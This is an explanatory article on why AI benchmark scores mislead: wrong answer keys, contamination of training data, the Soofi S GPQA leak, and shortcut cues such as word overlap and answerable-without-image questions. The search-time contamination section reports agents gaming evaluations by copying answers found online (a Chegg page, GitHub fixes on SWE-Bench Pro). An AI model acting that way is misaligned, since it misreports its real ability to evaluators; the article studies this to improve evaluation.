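A model can benefit from memorising only part of the answer key. If it answers 95% of the 940 sound items correctly, it scores 893. If it has also memorised 50 of the 60 wrong keys, it scores 943, three points more than the model that made no mistakes.

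Wrong answer keys also make differences between top models look smaller. Suppose two models have memorised nothing, and one answers 98% of questions correctly while the other answers 96%, so the second makes twice as many mistakes. If 6% of the keys are wrong and neither model matches a wrong key by luck, they score about 92.1% and 90.2%, and the second appears to make only about a quarter more mistakes.

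The highest score a model can honestly earn depends on what is wrong with the items. If a question has two correct answers and the key accepts only one, a model that knows the subject still has a reasonable chance of earning the point. An honest model could therefore score above 93.5% on MMLU, even though MMLU-Redux reports errors in 6.49% of the questions. If about 2.9% of the keys are wrong, as the rough estimate from Yue and Vance's figures suggests, the limit is closer to 97%. Leading models already score above 90%, so wrong keys could account for a substantial part of their remaining apparent errors. The limit is lower for Humanity's Last Exam, where experts dispute far more of the answers.

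Wrong answer keys often affect rankings less than scores. In the medical study, removing all 125 questions that the audit had flagged raised every model's score by two to three points, but the order of the 12 models stayed the same, except that one model moved ahead of another it had been tied with. This fits Dorner and Hardt's argument that wrong labels do little harm to a ranking as long as they affect all models in much the same way. Memorisation breaks that condition. In Dorner and Hardt's example, a weaker classifier has trained on part of the test set, so it gains a point on each item with a wrong label, while the better classifier loses one.

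## How does contamination raise scores?

Memorising the answer key is the simplest way for a model to gain from contamination. A model can also gain from reworded items or from other problems with the same solution, and an agent with a web browser can look up the answer during the test. Here are the main forms, using the item about Peter's shopping:

| Form | What the model meets | Example |
|---|---|---|
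| Verbatim copy | The item itself, often with its answer | A web page that quotes the question and the answer, 7 |
| Paraphrase | The same problem in other words | "What do four ice cream bars at 50 cents and twenty popsicles at 25 cents cost?" |
| Semantic duplicate | A different text that teaches how to solve the item | A problem about the cost of 30 pencils and 6 rulers |
| Practice on the test task | Many problems of the same general type | Thousands of school word problems with worked solutions |
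| Answer found during the test | The item and its answer, online | A page of GSM8K solutions that an agent opens while answering |

These forms overlap. A paraphrase is a very close semantic duplicate, and a loose semantic duplicate is hard to distinguish from an ordinary practice question.

### How 13-gram matching works

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words from the test. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI used runs of 13 words, called 13-grams. The method has four steps:

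1. Put the test item in lower case, remove the punctuation and split it into words.
2. List every run of 13 consecutive words.
3. Do the same with the training data, and look for runs that appear in both.
4. If there is a match, delete the training text, or mark the item as "dirty" and report a separate score for the clean items.

Suppose the item reads: "Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each. How many dollars does he spend?" If each price counts as one word, the item has 21 words, so it contains nine runs of 13 consecutive words. The first run is "peter buys 20 popsicles at 0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at". A web page that quotes the whole question matches all nine.

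Suppose the training data contains this version: "For a party, Peter picked up 4 ice cream bars at 50 cents apiece and 20 popsicles at 25 cents apiece. What was the bill in dollars?" The answer is still 7, but the longest run the two texts share is five words ("4 ice cream bars at"), so the search finds nothing.

Even a tiny change can prevent a match. Those same five words belong to all nine runs in the original question, so a page that quotes the question but writes "four" instead of "4" produces no match. Longer items are harder to miss, because somebody would have to change at least one word in every stretch of 13 to avoid a match.

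The method can also estimate how much contamination raised scores, by comparing results on clean and contaminated items. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 used this approach and estimated gains of up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests of common sense. But if the "clean" group includes items the model has seen in paraphrased form, the comparison understates the gain.

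### Models trained on copies of MATH

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of verbatim copies by training small models from scratch, with between 34 million and 344 million parameters. They used MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions, in which a model has to write out a solution. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set into the training text and trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

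Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about the same as those trained on none. Scores jumped to the maximum near 100 copies.

The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest's. A developer is unlikely to include that many copies by accident.

Schaeffer and colleagues then made two altered versions of the problems. One reworded each problem but kept the numbers, and the other kept the wording but changed the numbers and the answer. In the results they list, which go up to 316 copies, no model solved more than two out of 5,000 changed problems (0.04%), which is no better than the uncontaminated models did. The models had memorised text without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere.

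However, the uncontaminated models also scored close to zero on MATH. Models this small can hardly do competition mathematics, so the experiment could not have shown much generalization even if larger models are capable of it.

The longer a solution is, the more likely a model is to make a mistake when reciting it. If a model reproduces each token correctly 99.5% of the time, it will recite a 100-token solution without error about 61% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 13% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this effect when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its words more randomly. In the largest model, with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400.

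Multiple-choice tests are easier to contaminate, since a model only has to prefer the right option. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions from seven such benchmarks into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, and compared them with questions they had held back:

| Parameters | Questions held back | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
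| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the larger model's score by more than 15 points. Ten copies had barely raised scores on MATH, but Schaeffer and colleagues' models were also smaller.

### How fresh text dilutes the copies

The models in that table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla amount. Companies now train on far more text, over ten times that amount for Llama 3 70B. Bordt and colleagues found that the extra text weakens the effect of contamination. When they trained a 124-million-parameter model on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies made no measurable difference.

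They also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, by adding four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of that gain disappeared.

It's less clear whether the effect of heavy contamination ever disappears completely. Bordt and colleagues report that even the effect of 144 copies vanished after a small model trained on five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text. A follow-up, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), found that the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after the same amount of clean text. It also found a significant effect for the smallest number of copies but not for those in between, probably because the groups of questions differed in difficulty. Small leftover effects in this kind of experiment are therefore hard to interpret.

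Dilution works only if enough new text follows the copies. When Bordt and colleagues kept reusing the same 100 million tokens, the model stopped forgetting and kept part of its advantage. Models also retained questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, as might happen if a popular benchmark is quoted widely online.

### Duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo models, so *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) could search the Olmo 3 data for semantic duplicates. The search covered a random 1% of the text from the main stage of training and all of the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total.

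Software converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each benchmark item, the team took the closest matches and used a Gemini model to check whether they were duplicates. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs the first had flagged.

Researchers found duplicates in the training data for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the items they checked from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. One MBPP item asks for a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single plain list. The training data contained a function that does the same thing with different names and a different method. A model that has learned from that function can solve the MBPP item, but a search for matching words won't find the duplicate.

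The MBPP figure is convincing because about 40% of the closest matches turned out to be duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain because the judges could consider up to 500 candidates per problem. At that number, wrongly flagging just 3 in every 1,000 unrelated texts would alone produce a figure near 76%. A human check of a sample found that the first judge had wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, though the second judge will have removed some of these errors. But the first judge also missed many real duplicates, and the team had left out 99% of the text from the main stage. Spiesberger and colleagues consider both figures underestimates.

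They then ran the confirmed duplicates through the filters that several developers use:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-word runs, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own process | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's process | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

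No single filter removed more than about 6.5%. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, which may have removed the easiest duplicates and made every filter look less effective than it is. Still, these filters were designed to find matching text, and semantic duplicates by definition have little of it.

Olmo 3's data also contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since corrected this. A word-for-word check can find such copies, but only if someone runs it on the files that contain them.

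Some developers now compare texts by meaning as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. That is about five million pairs, which is manageable. Checking the trillions of tokens in a full training run the same way would take far more computing. Spiesberger and colleagues needed eight high-end processors for about two days just to convert their 260 gigabytes of data.

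### Gains on items the model has never seen

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 further (fine-tuned it) on only one half. The training items were either exact copies or newly made semantic duplicates, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on both halves and on a control benchmark, a separately built test of a similar ability.

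The third benchmark, besides ZebraLogic and MBPP, was MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. Where the team made duplicates in several ways, the table gives the range:

| | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies, practised half | 87.9% | 48.4% | 63.0% |
| Exact copies, unseen half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
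| Semantic duplicates, practised half | 85.7–87.5% | 28.0–39.2% | 55.1% |
| Semantic duplicates, unseen half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Control benchmark, before | 28.3% | 50.1% | 55.3% |
| Control benchmark, after semantic duplicates | 28.3–29.8% | 49.3–50.7% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points both on stories it had trained on and on stories it had never seen. Fine-tuning on texts that were only similar to MuSR items had almost no effect. The control score didn't change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at unseen items from the same benchmark but not at related benchmarks.

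The MuSR result is strong evidence that learning spread within the benchmark, but only weak evidence that it spread no further. The control was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, while guessing would give about 24%. When a model does little better than chance, a real but modest improvement in reasoning may not show up in the score, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge.

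The other two benchmarks don't fit the pattern well. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates did not raise the score on unseen puzzles, and one type lowered the score by more than eight points. This test was already compromised because Olmo 3 had trained on about half of the puzzles. Its control benchmark, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, so it is a poor measure of skill at logic puzzles.

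Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by 11.7 points. The score on unseen MBPP items rose by 7.2 points, and the difference between the two gains is small enough to be due to chance. HumanEval also asks for short Python functions, so the model may have become better at writing them, which would be a real skill.

### What counts as a realistic rate?

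Fine-tuning on half a benchmark is an extreme case, so the team also tried to imitate natural contamination. They had found that about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP items were real duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each item.

They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items. Then they fine-tuned three models on the mixture and compared them with versions trained only on ordinary examples. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored higher on the 125 unseen items by 11.4 points (Olmo 3), 9.9 (Qwen3) and 11.4 (Qwen3.5).

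The two Qwen results are more solid than the Olmo 3 result. The clean and contaminated versions of Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes, and much of the later gap arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. If it had stayed at 57.4%, the contaminated version would have led by about 5 points.

The "realistic" rate comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises appear all over the web, while the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched. Duplicates also made up 5% of the whole mixture because all 125 items had them at once. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if MuSR were as widely duplicated as MBPP and the duplicates turned up during fine-tuning.

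### Why rewording exposes only one kind of gain

Schaeffer and colleagues' models lost all their gains when the problems changed, while Spiesberger and colleagues' models did better even on items they had never seen. These results are compatible because the first group of models recalled exact text, while the second learned something about how to solve a type of problem.

Size is one likely reason. The models in the second study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, at least 20 times as many as the largest in the first. They could also already do the task to some extent. Olmo 3 solved two-thirds of the MuSR items before it saw any duplicates. A model with that much ability can learn a method from a worked solution, but one that can't do any competition mathematics can only memorise the text.

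The stage of training probably matters too. Schaeffer and colleagues mixed the copies into their models' initial training text, while Spiesberger and colleagues added theirs during fine-tuning. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on MATH's separate practice problems, the heavily contaminated ones became worse at predicting the memorised solutions. But in 14 of 17 cases, fine-tuning made models better at predicting solutions to problems with changed numbers, so even these small models had started to replace recall with something more general. No experiment has varied size and stage separately on the same benchmark, so we can't say which matters more.

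Large models can also recall answers they saw in training. When Olmo 3 was trained on exact copies of some MBPP items, its score rose 16.6 points on those items and only 2.4 on the rest.

Rewording the items or changing their numbers can detect a model that has memorised the answers, but not one that has learned patterns common to the benchmark's items, because those patterns also help it on items it has never seen. Tests made of entirely new items in the same style, such as GSM1k for GSM8K, have the same limit. Rewording may even miss some memorisation, if a large model can match the reworded problem to the original.

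### Practice on the test task

Developers can also raise a model's scores by training it on the type of task a benchmark contains, without using any of the test items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that this makes comparisons between models misleading, though it isn't malpractice. One model may beat another only because it was trained more on, say, multiple-choice exam questions.

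To correct for differences in practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same task data before the test. On MMLU, newer models had appeared to get higher scores than older ones from the same amount of computing power. After the fine-tuning, old and new models followed the same curve relating scores to computing power. The newer models' apparent advantage had come from practice on the task.

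The adjustment also affected emergence, the apparent tendency of some abilities to show up suddenly once models reach a certain size. When models had equal practice, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at much smaller sizes, and most of the sudden jumps Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined disappeared. The smaller models may have had the knowledge but been unfamiliar with the test format.

Whether such practice is a problem depends on what the score is used for. A firm that wants a model to write short Python functions benefits if the model has practised writing them. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a broader version of this objection, that shallow learning may not matter if developers can train models on every common task. They reply that developers should then say so, and that such a model might still fail on unfamiliar problems. Their reply is right for anyone who treats a score as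 evidence of general reasoning, because general reasoning should work on unfamiliar problems.

### GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S

In July 2026, it came to light that deliberate practice had accidentally turned into contamination in the case of Soofi S, a language model for German and English that a consortium of German research institutes and companies had released. The model's technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), describes what went wrong.

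The training data included a collection called QA-base, which was supposed to contain paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Many benchmarks are divided into a "train" split for practice and a "test" split for evaluation, and the consortium's software selected the splits labeled "train". But GPQA, the expert-written science test, has no practice questions. Its builders published all of its test questions as a single split, which Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, labels "train" by default. The software therefore took the test questions, and paraphrases of them went into the training data in English and machine-translated German.

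QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training, and the GPQA questions were just part of QA-base. Dilution was unlikely, though, because the consortium added the questions in this late phase and tested a version of the model saved at the end of it, with no long stretch of fresh text in between.

During this phase, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. Nobody on the team was suspicious, because the rise was gradual and other scores also rose, by 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Outsiders found the problem shortly after the release by reading the published training data.

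Droste and colleagues don't estimate how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak, and nobody can determine the exact amount without a second model trained on clean data. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano is a useful comparison because it has the same architecture as Soofi S but different training data. Soofi S originally led it by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). Soofi S led by only 1.1 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 1.2 points on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and was slightly behind on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The much larger lead on the one leaked science test suggests that the leak accounts for much of that lead.

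The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models it had compared. An audit found the same labelling error in three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to test Soofi S. The Decoder also reports that Ellamind confirmed the results with test data it had kept secret. This is useful evidence, but the check wasn't independent because Ellamind belongs to the consortium.

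To prevent a repeat, the consortium now keeps a list of approved splits for each benchmark and searches its final training data for runs of words from its tests. The list addresses the cause, but the word search would probably have missed most of these questions, since they were paraphrases and many were in German.

Publishing the training data exposed the error. A company that kept its data secret could make the same mistake, and outsiders would see only a steadily rising score.

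### Answers found online during the test

An agent that can search the web doesn't need to have trained on an item, as the model that copied fixes from GitHub on SWE-Bench Pro showed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with medical questions, which exam-preparation websites and forums often reproduce. They distinguish three levels of leakage:

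- The search results point to websites that host benchmarks or exam questions.
- The agent opens a page that contains the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- The agent opens a page that contains both the question and the answer.

Researchers ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning they could read in full, on questions from six benchmarks. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent opened a page containing the answer for about 24% of questions. The share was about 8% for the medical part of MMLU and roughly 3% or less for the other four benchmarks. In one case, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help website, dropped its own reasoning and gave that answer.

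Another agent, Gemini Deep Research, visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. Tongyi did so for under 3% of MedQA questions. The rate measured for one agent is therefore a poor guide to another's, even on the same questions.

Finding the answer online usually raised accuracy, but finding only a website that hosts benchmarks did not do so consistently. On MedMCQA, Tongyi was right 97.5% of the time when it had found a page with the answer without first opening one that showed only the question, compared with 84.4% when its searches had turned up only benchmark-hosting sites. Some of this difference may be because widely copied questions are easier.

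The effect on overall scores was smaller, because the agent would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. Wang and colleagues estimated that scores were inflated by up to 4%. The highest figure is for a set of only 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where a handful of answers can change the score by that much.

Web access also helps in legitimate ways. It raised Tongyi's score on MedMCQA from 72.5% to 87.3%, and part of that gain came from reading about medicine. An evaluator can't distinguish this from copying by looking at the score alone, so they have to read the record of which pages the agent opened.

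## How can a model answer correctly by a shortcut?

A model can also score too highly on items it has never seen in any form, if some feature of the items predicts the correct answer in the benchmark but not in the wider task. For example, CV-Bench, a test of how well models understand pictures, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that the books were closer in 60 of the 64 such questions that involve books. A model that always chose the books would get 94% of those questions right without looking at a picture, though in a real room the books may well be farther away.

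A model can learn a shortcut from practice questions made in the same way as the test. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, on 10,000 new questions built from the templates of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, but using videos of a separate set of rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points, to 57.1. Its score without the video also rose, by 18.8 points, to 44.7. It had probably learned patterns in the answers, such as 2 being correct for over half of the counting questions.

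### What a cue is worth

Suppose a test has 300 questions with three options each, and half of the questions contain a cue that points to the right option 90% of the time. A program that follows the cue gets 135 of those 150 questions right, and by guessing on the other 150 it gets about 50 more. It scores about 185 out of 300, or 62%, without any of the skill being tested. Guessing on every question would give about 33%.

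The cue also helps a model that has some of the skill. If a model can solve 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest, it scores 60%. If it uses the cue on the rest, and the cue is just as common among those questions, it scores 77%.

Suppose somebody writes new questions in which the cue always points to a wrong option. The program that follows the cue gets all 150 of those questions wrong and scores about 17% overall, half of what guessing would give. Such questions can expose a shortcut because a model that only lacks the skill should score about as well as chance, not far below it.

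### HANS and the word-overlap rule

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models trained on MultiNLI, a crowdsourced test of whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models labeled the second sentence as following from the first whenever all its words appeared in the first. The MultiNLI training data contained 2,419 pairs with this overlap, and the rule gave the right answer for 2,158 of them (89%).

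The HANS test contains sentence pairs on which the rule works and pairs on which it fails. "The actor advised the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer was advised by the actor". But "The lawyer visited the doctors" doesn't follow from "The doctors visited the lawyer", even though the words are the same. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. One is that any unbroken stretch of the first sentence is true, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The other is that any complete clause in the first sentence is true, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

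For each of the three rules, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates that fit the rule and five that break it. They filled each template 1,000 times to make 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that combine freely, so a model couldn't reject a sentence just because it sounded odd.

Four models took the test, including BERT, one of the best at the time. They were nearly always right on pairs where the rule works, but mostly scored below 10% where it fails, though guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but 0% on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, like the one about the doctors. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well whether the rule worked or failed, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' results.

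McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and most of the retrained models did very well on HANS. BERT's MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that score could hardly show whether BERT relied on the rule or had largely stopped using it.

The extra training could also create new shortcuts. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra pairs. BERT then scored 0% on pairs in which a passive first sentence did imply the second. The extra pairs still included many passives that don't imply the second sentence, so BERT had probably learned that passives never do.

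These models are now old, but Gevers and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which newer models still exploited word overlap in tests of this kind.

### Answering from the options alone

Unlike HANS, a partial-input baseline doesn't require the tester to guess which shortcut the models are using. The tester withholds a part of the item that a model should need and checks whether the score stays above chance. Two teams did this in 2018 by hiding the captions in SNLI. In a multiple-choice test, the simplest version is to hide the question.

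Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They then tested it on items it hadn't trained on:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score from options alone | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 41% | 10% |
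| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 34% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Popular falsehoods | 83% | 50% |
| GoldenSwag | Common sense | 93% | 25% |
| MMMU-Pro | University questions with images | 51% | 10% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which should make guessing harder. But GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell from correct ones. They found an even higher score, 61%, on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model.

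Some cues are very simple. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a program that uses six features of an answer in TruthfulQA, including its length and how often it uses negation or hedging words. Given a randomly chosen true answer and a randomly chosen false one, the program ranks the true one higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation is the most useful feature.

Formatting can also reveal the answer. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a program has to tell machine-written text from human writing. On three sets of research texts, a program that counted only line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes could pick out the machine-written text from a random pair, one human and one machine, between 94.3% and 99.7% of the time. These marks mostly reflect how the benchmark builders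 processed the files, rather than differences in writing style, which would be a fair clue to who wrote a text.

Large models can also do well when given only the answer options, without any training on them. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models beat chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science test where guessing gives about 25%.

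### Answering image questions without the image

Three teams have tested whether models need the picture in questions that are supposed to be about one. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, used picture quizzes from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models on six benchmarks, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested 13 versions of openly available models on six medical ones. Here are some of their results:

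| Team | Model | Benchmark | With image | Without image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-5 | JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% | 25% |
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-5 | NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% | 20% |
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% | 20% |
| Asadi and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% |
| Asadi and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro, four options | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% |
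| Wang and colleagues | 13 open versions, average | Six medical benchmarks | 62.6% | 54.0% | roughly 20% |

The JAMA questions include a description of the patient, and a good doctor could often make the diagnosis from that. So even if the JAMA result looks the worst, it is mainly poor evidence that GPT-5 can read medical images, and it may still reflect medical knowledge. The 175 NEJM questions are more revealing because clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer them without the picture, and many consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?"

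Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. That figure is not corrected for guessing. One of their benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that was right 70% of the time with images could keep 71% of its score by guessing at random. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its score without images, but only 45% of the part above chance.

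They also trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model they started from came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training. This is strong evidence that many of the benchmark's answers can be worked out from its text alone.

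A low score without the image is harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 NEJM questions because it usually refused to answer. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for a guess than when they asked the question without mentioning the missing image. When the prompt didn't mention it, models often described an image that didn't exist. A tester who tries only one prompt may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

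### Does the model use the cue when it sees the whole item?

A high partial-input score proves that the part of the item the model saw carries information about the answer, but the model may not rely on that information when it has the whole item. Similarly, a student who could guess well from the options may still read the question and work out the answer.

The options can also support legitimate reasoning. Balepur and colleagues read 180 explanations that three models gave for their answers to ARC questions when shown only the options. Some models used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out what the question was. When they guessed the question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if their answer was right, but only 9% of the time if it was wrong.

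Working out the missing question takes some knowledge of science, so a model that answers correctly this way isn't simply exploiting a flaw in the benchmark. But Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models remembered some questions from training. A model's written explanation may also differ from how it chose its answer.

Another approach is to check whether models do better on items whose answers a simple program can predict. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained simple programs on the words and word pairs in 19 benchmarks, and the programs predicted the answers well on several. Only some of the 44 language models they studied did better on the predictable items, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive. Predictable items may also be easier for other reasons.

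The best test for a shortcut is to change the cue, leave the rest of the item alone and see whether the model's answer changes. Balepur and colleagues did this with an ARC question about which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, correctly chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out. This doesn't show how the model would answer if it also saw the question.

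Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on a larger scale with complete medical questions. In 306 of them, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. GPT-5.4 edited the options to remove the difference, and 17 model versions then answered both forms of each question 20 times. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, so the edits hadn't just made the questions harder in general.

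This is good evidence that models use the length of an option even when they can see everything else. Some of the edited options may have become more convincing for medical reasons, although reviewers judged 142 of a sample of 150 edited questions medically valid. The effect on the whole score may be small, because the 306 questions are about 4% of the 7,706 that Wang and colleagues examined. If no others had the problem, the cue would add about a quarter of a point to the overall score.

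A model can also stop relying on cues once it has the information it needs. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options in the 175 NEJM questions, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without the image but rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with it. Each change is ten questions or fewer and could be due to chance, but GPT-5 showed no sign of depending on the order of the options when it could see the image.

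### Training a diagnostic model on the test set

A benchmark builder can look for cues before release by training a model on the test. Brown and colleagues split a benchmark into five parts and train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four of them. They test it on the fifth and repeat the process until each part has been used for testing. If the model scores higher than it did before training, the gain comes from patterns in the text, since the model gets no images and never trains on the questions it is tested on. Checking the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench takes 36 minutes on one processor.

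On CV-Bench, where guessing gives about 42%, this raised the text-only score from 47.3% to 60.3%. On VSI-Bench, the score rose from 24.7% to 42.7%, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The score hardly changed on MMMU, an earlier version of MMMU-Pro, even though GPT-4o can answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image. GPT-4o probably answers them from general knowledge, which this method isn't designed to detect.

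The method can also exaggerate a problem. Several VSI-Bench questions may be about the same room, so a model can use what it learns about the room from one question to answer another. Brown and colleagues also tried a simpler program based on features such as the average size of each kind of object. Its score fell from 43.0 to 38.8 when they kept all the questions about a room in the same part. The two diagnostics flagged largely different questions, so a builder who deletes only the questions flagged by one of them may leave many other cues in place.

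### Removing items that simple models solve

Builders can delete the items that a simple model can answer. Brown and colleagues describe AFLite, a method from 2020 that trains simple classifiers on part of a dataset, removes the items in the rest that they predict most reliably, and repeats the process. Repetition matters because deleting items can create new cues, as with the word "no" in SNLI.

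Brown and colleagues used handwritten filters to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. The LLaVA model they had trained on practice questions then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. Its advantage from seeing the video therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while deleting the same number of questions at random left that advantage unchanged on average. But the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so the new version tests a different mix of skills.

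Filtering also removes items that models got right by luck. Asadi and colleagues delete every question that any tested model answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images. If all three models had guessed independently, the filter would still have removed about 49%, because the chance that all three guess wrong is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

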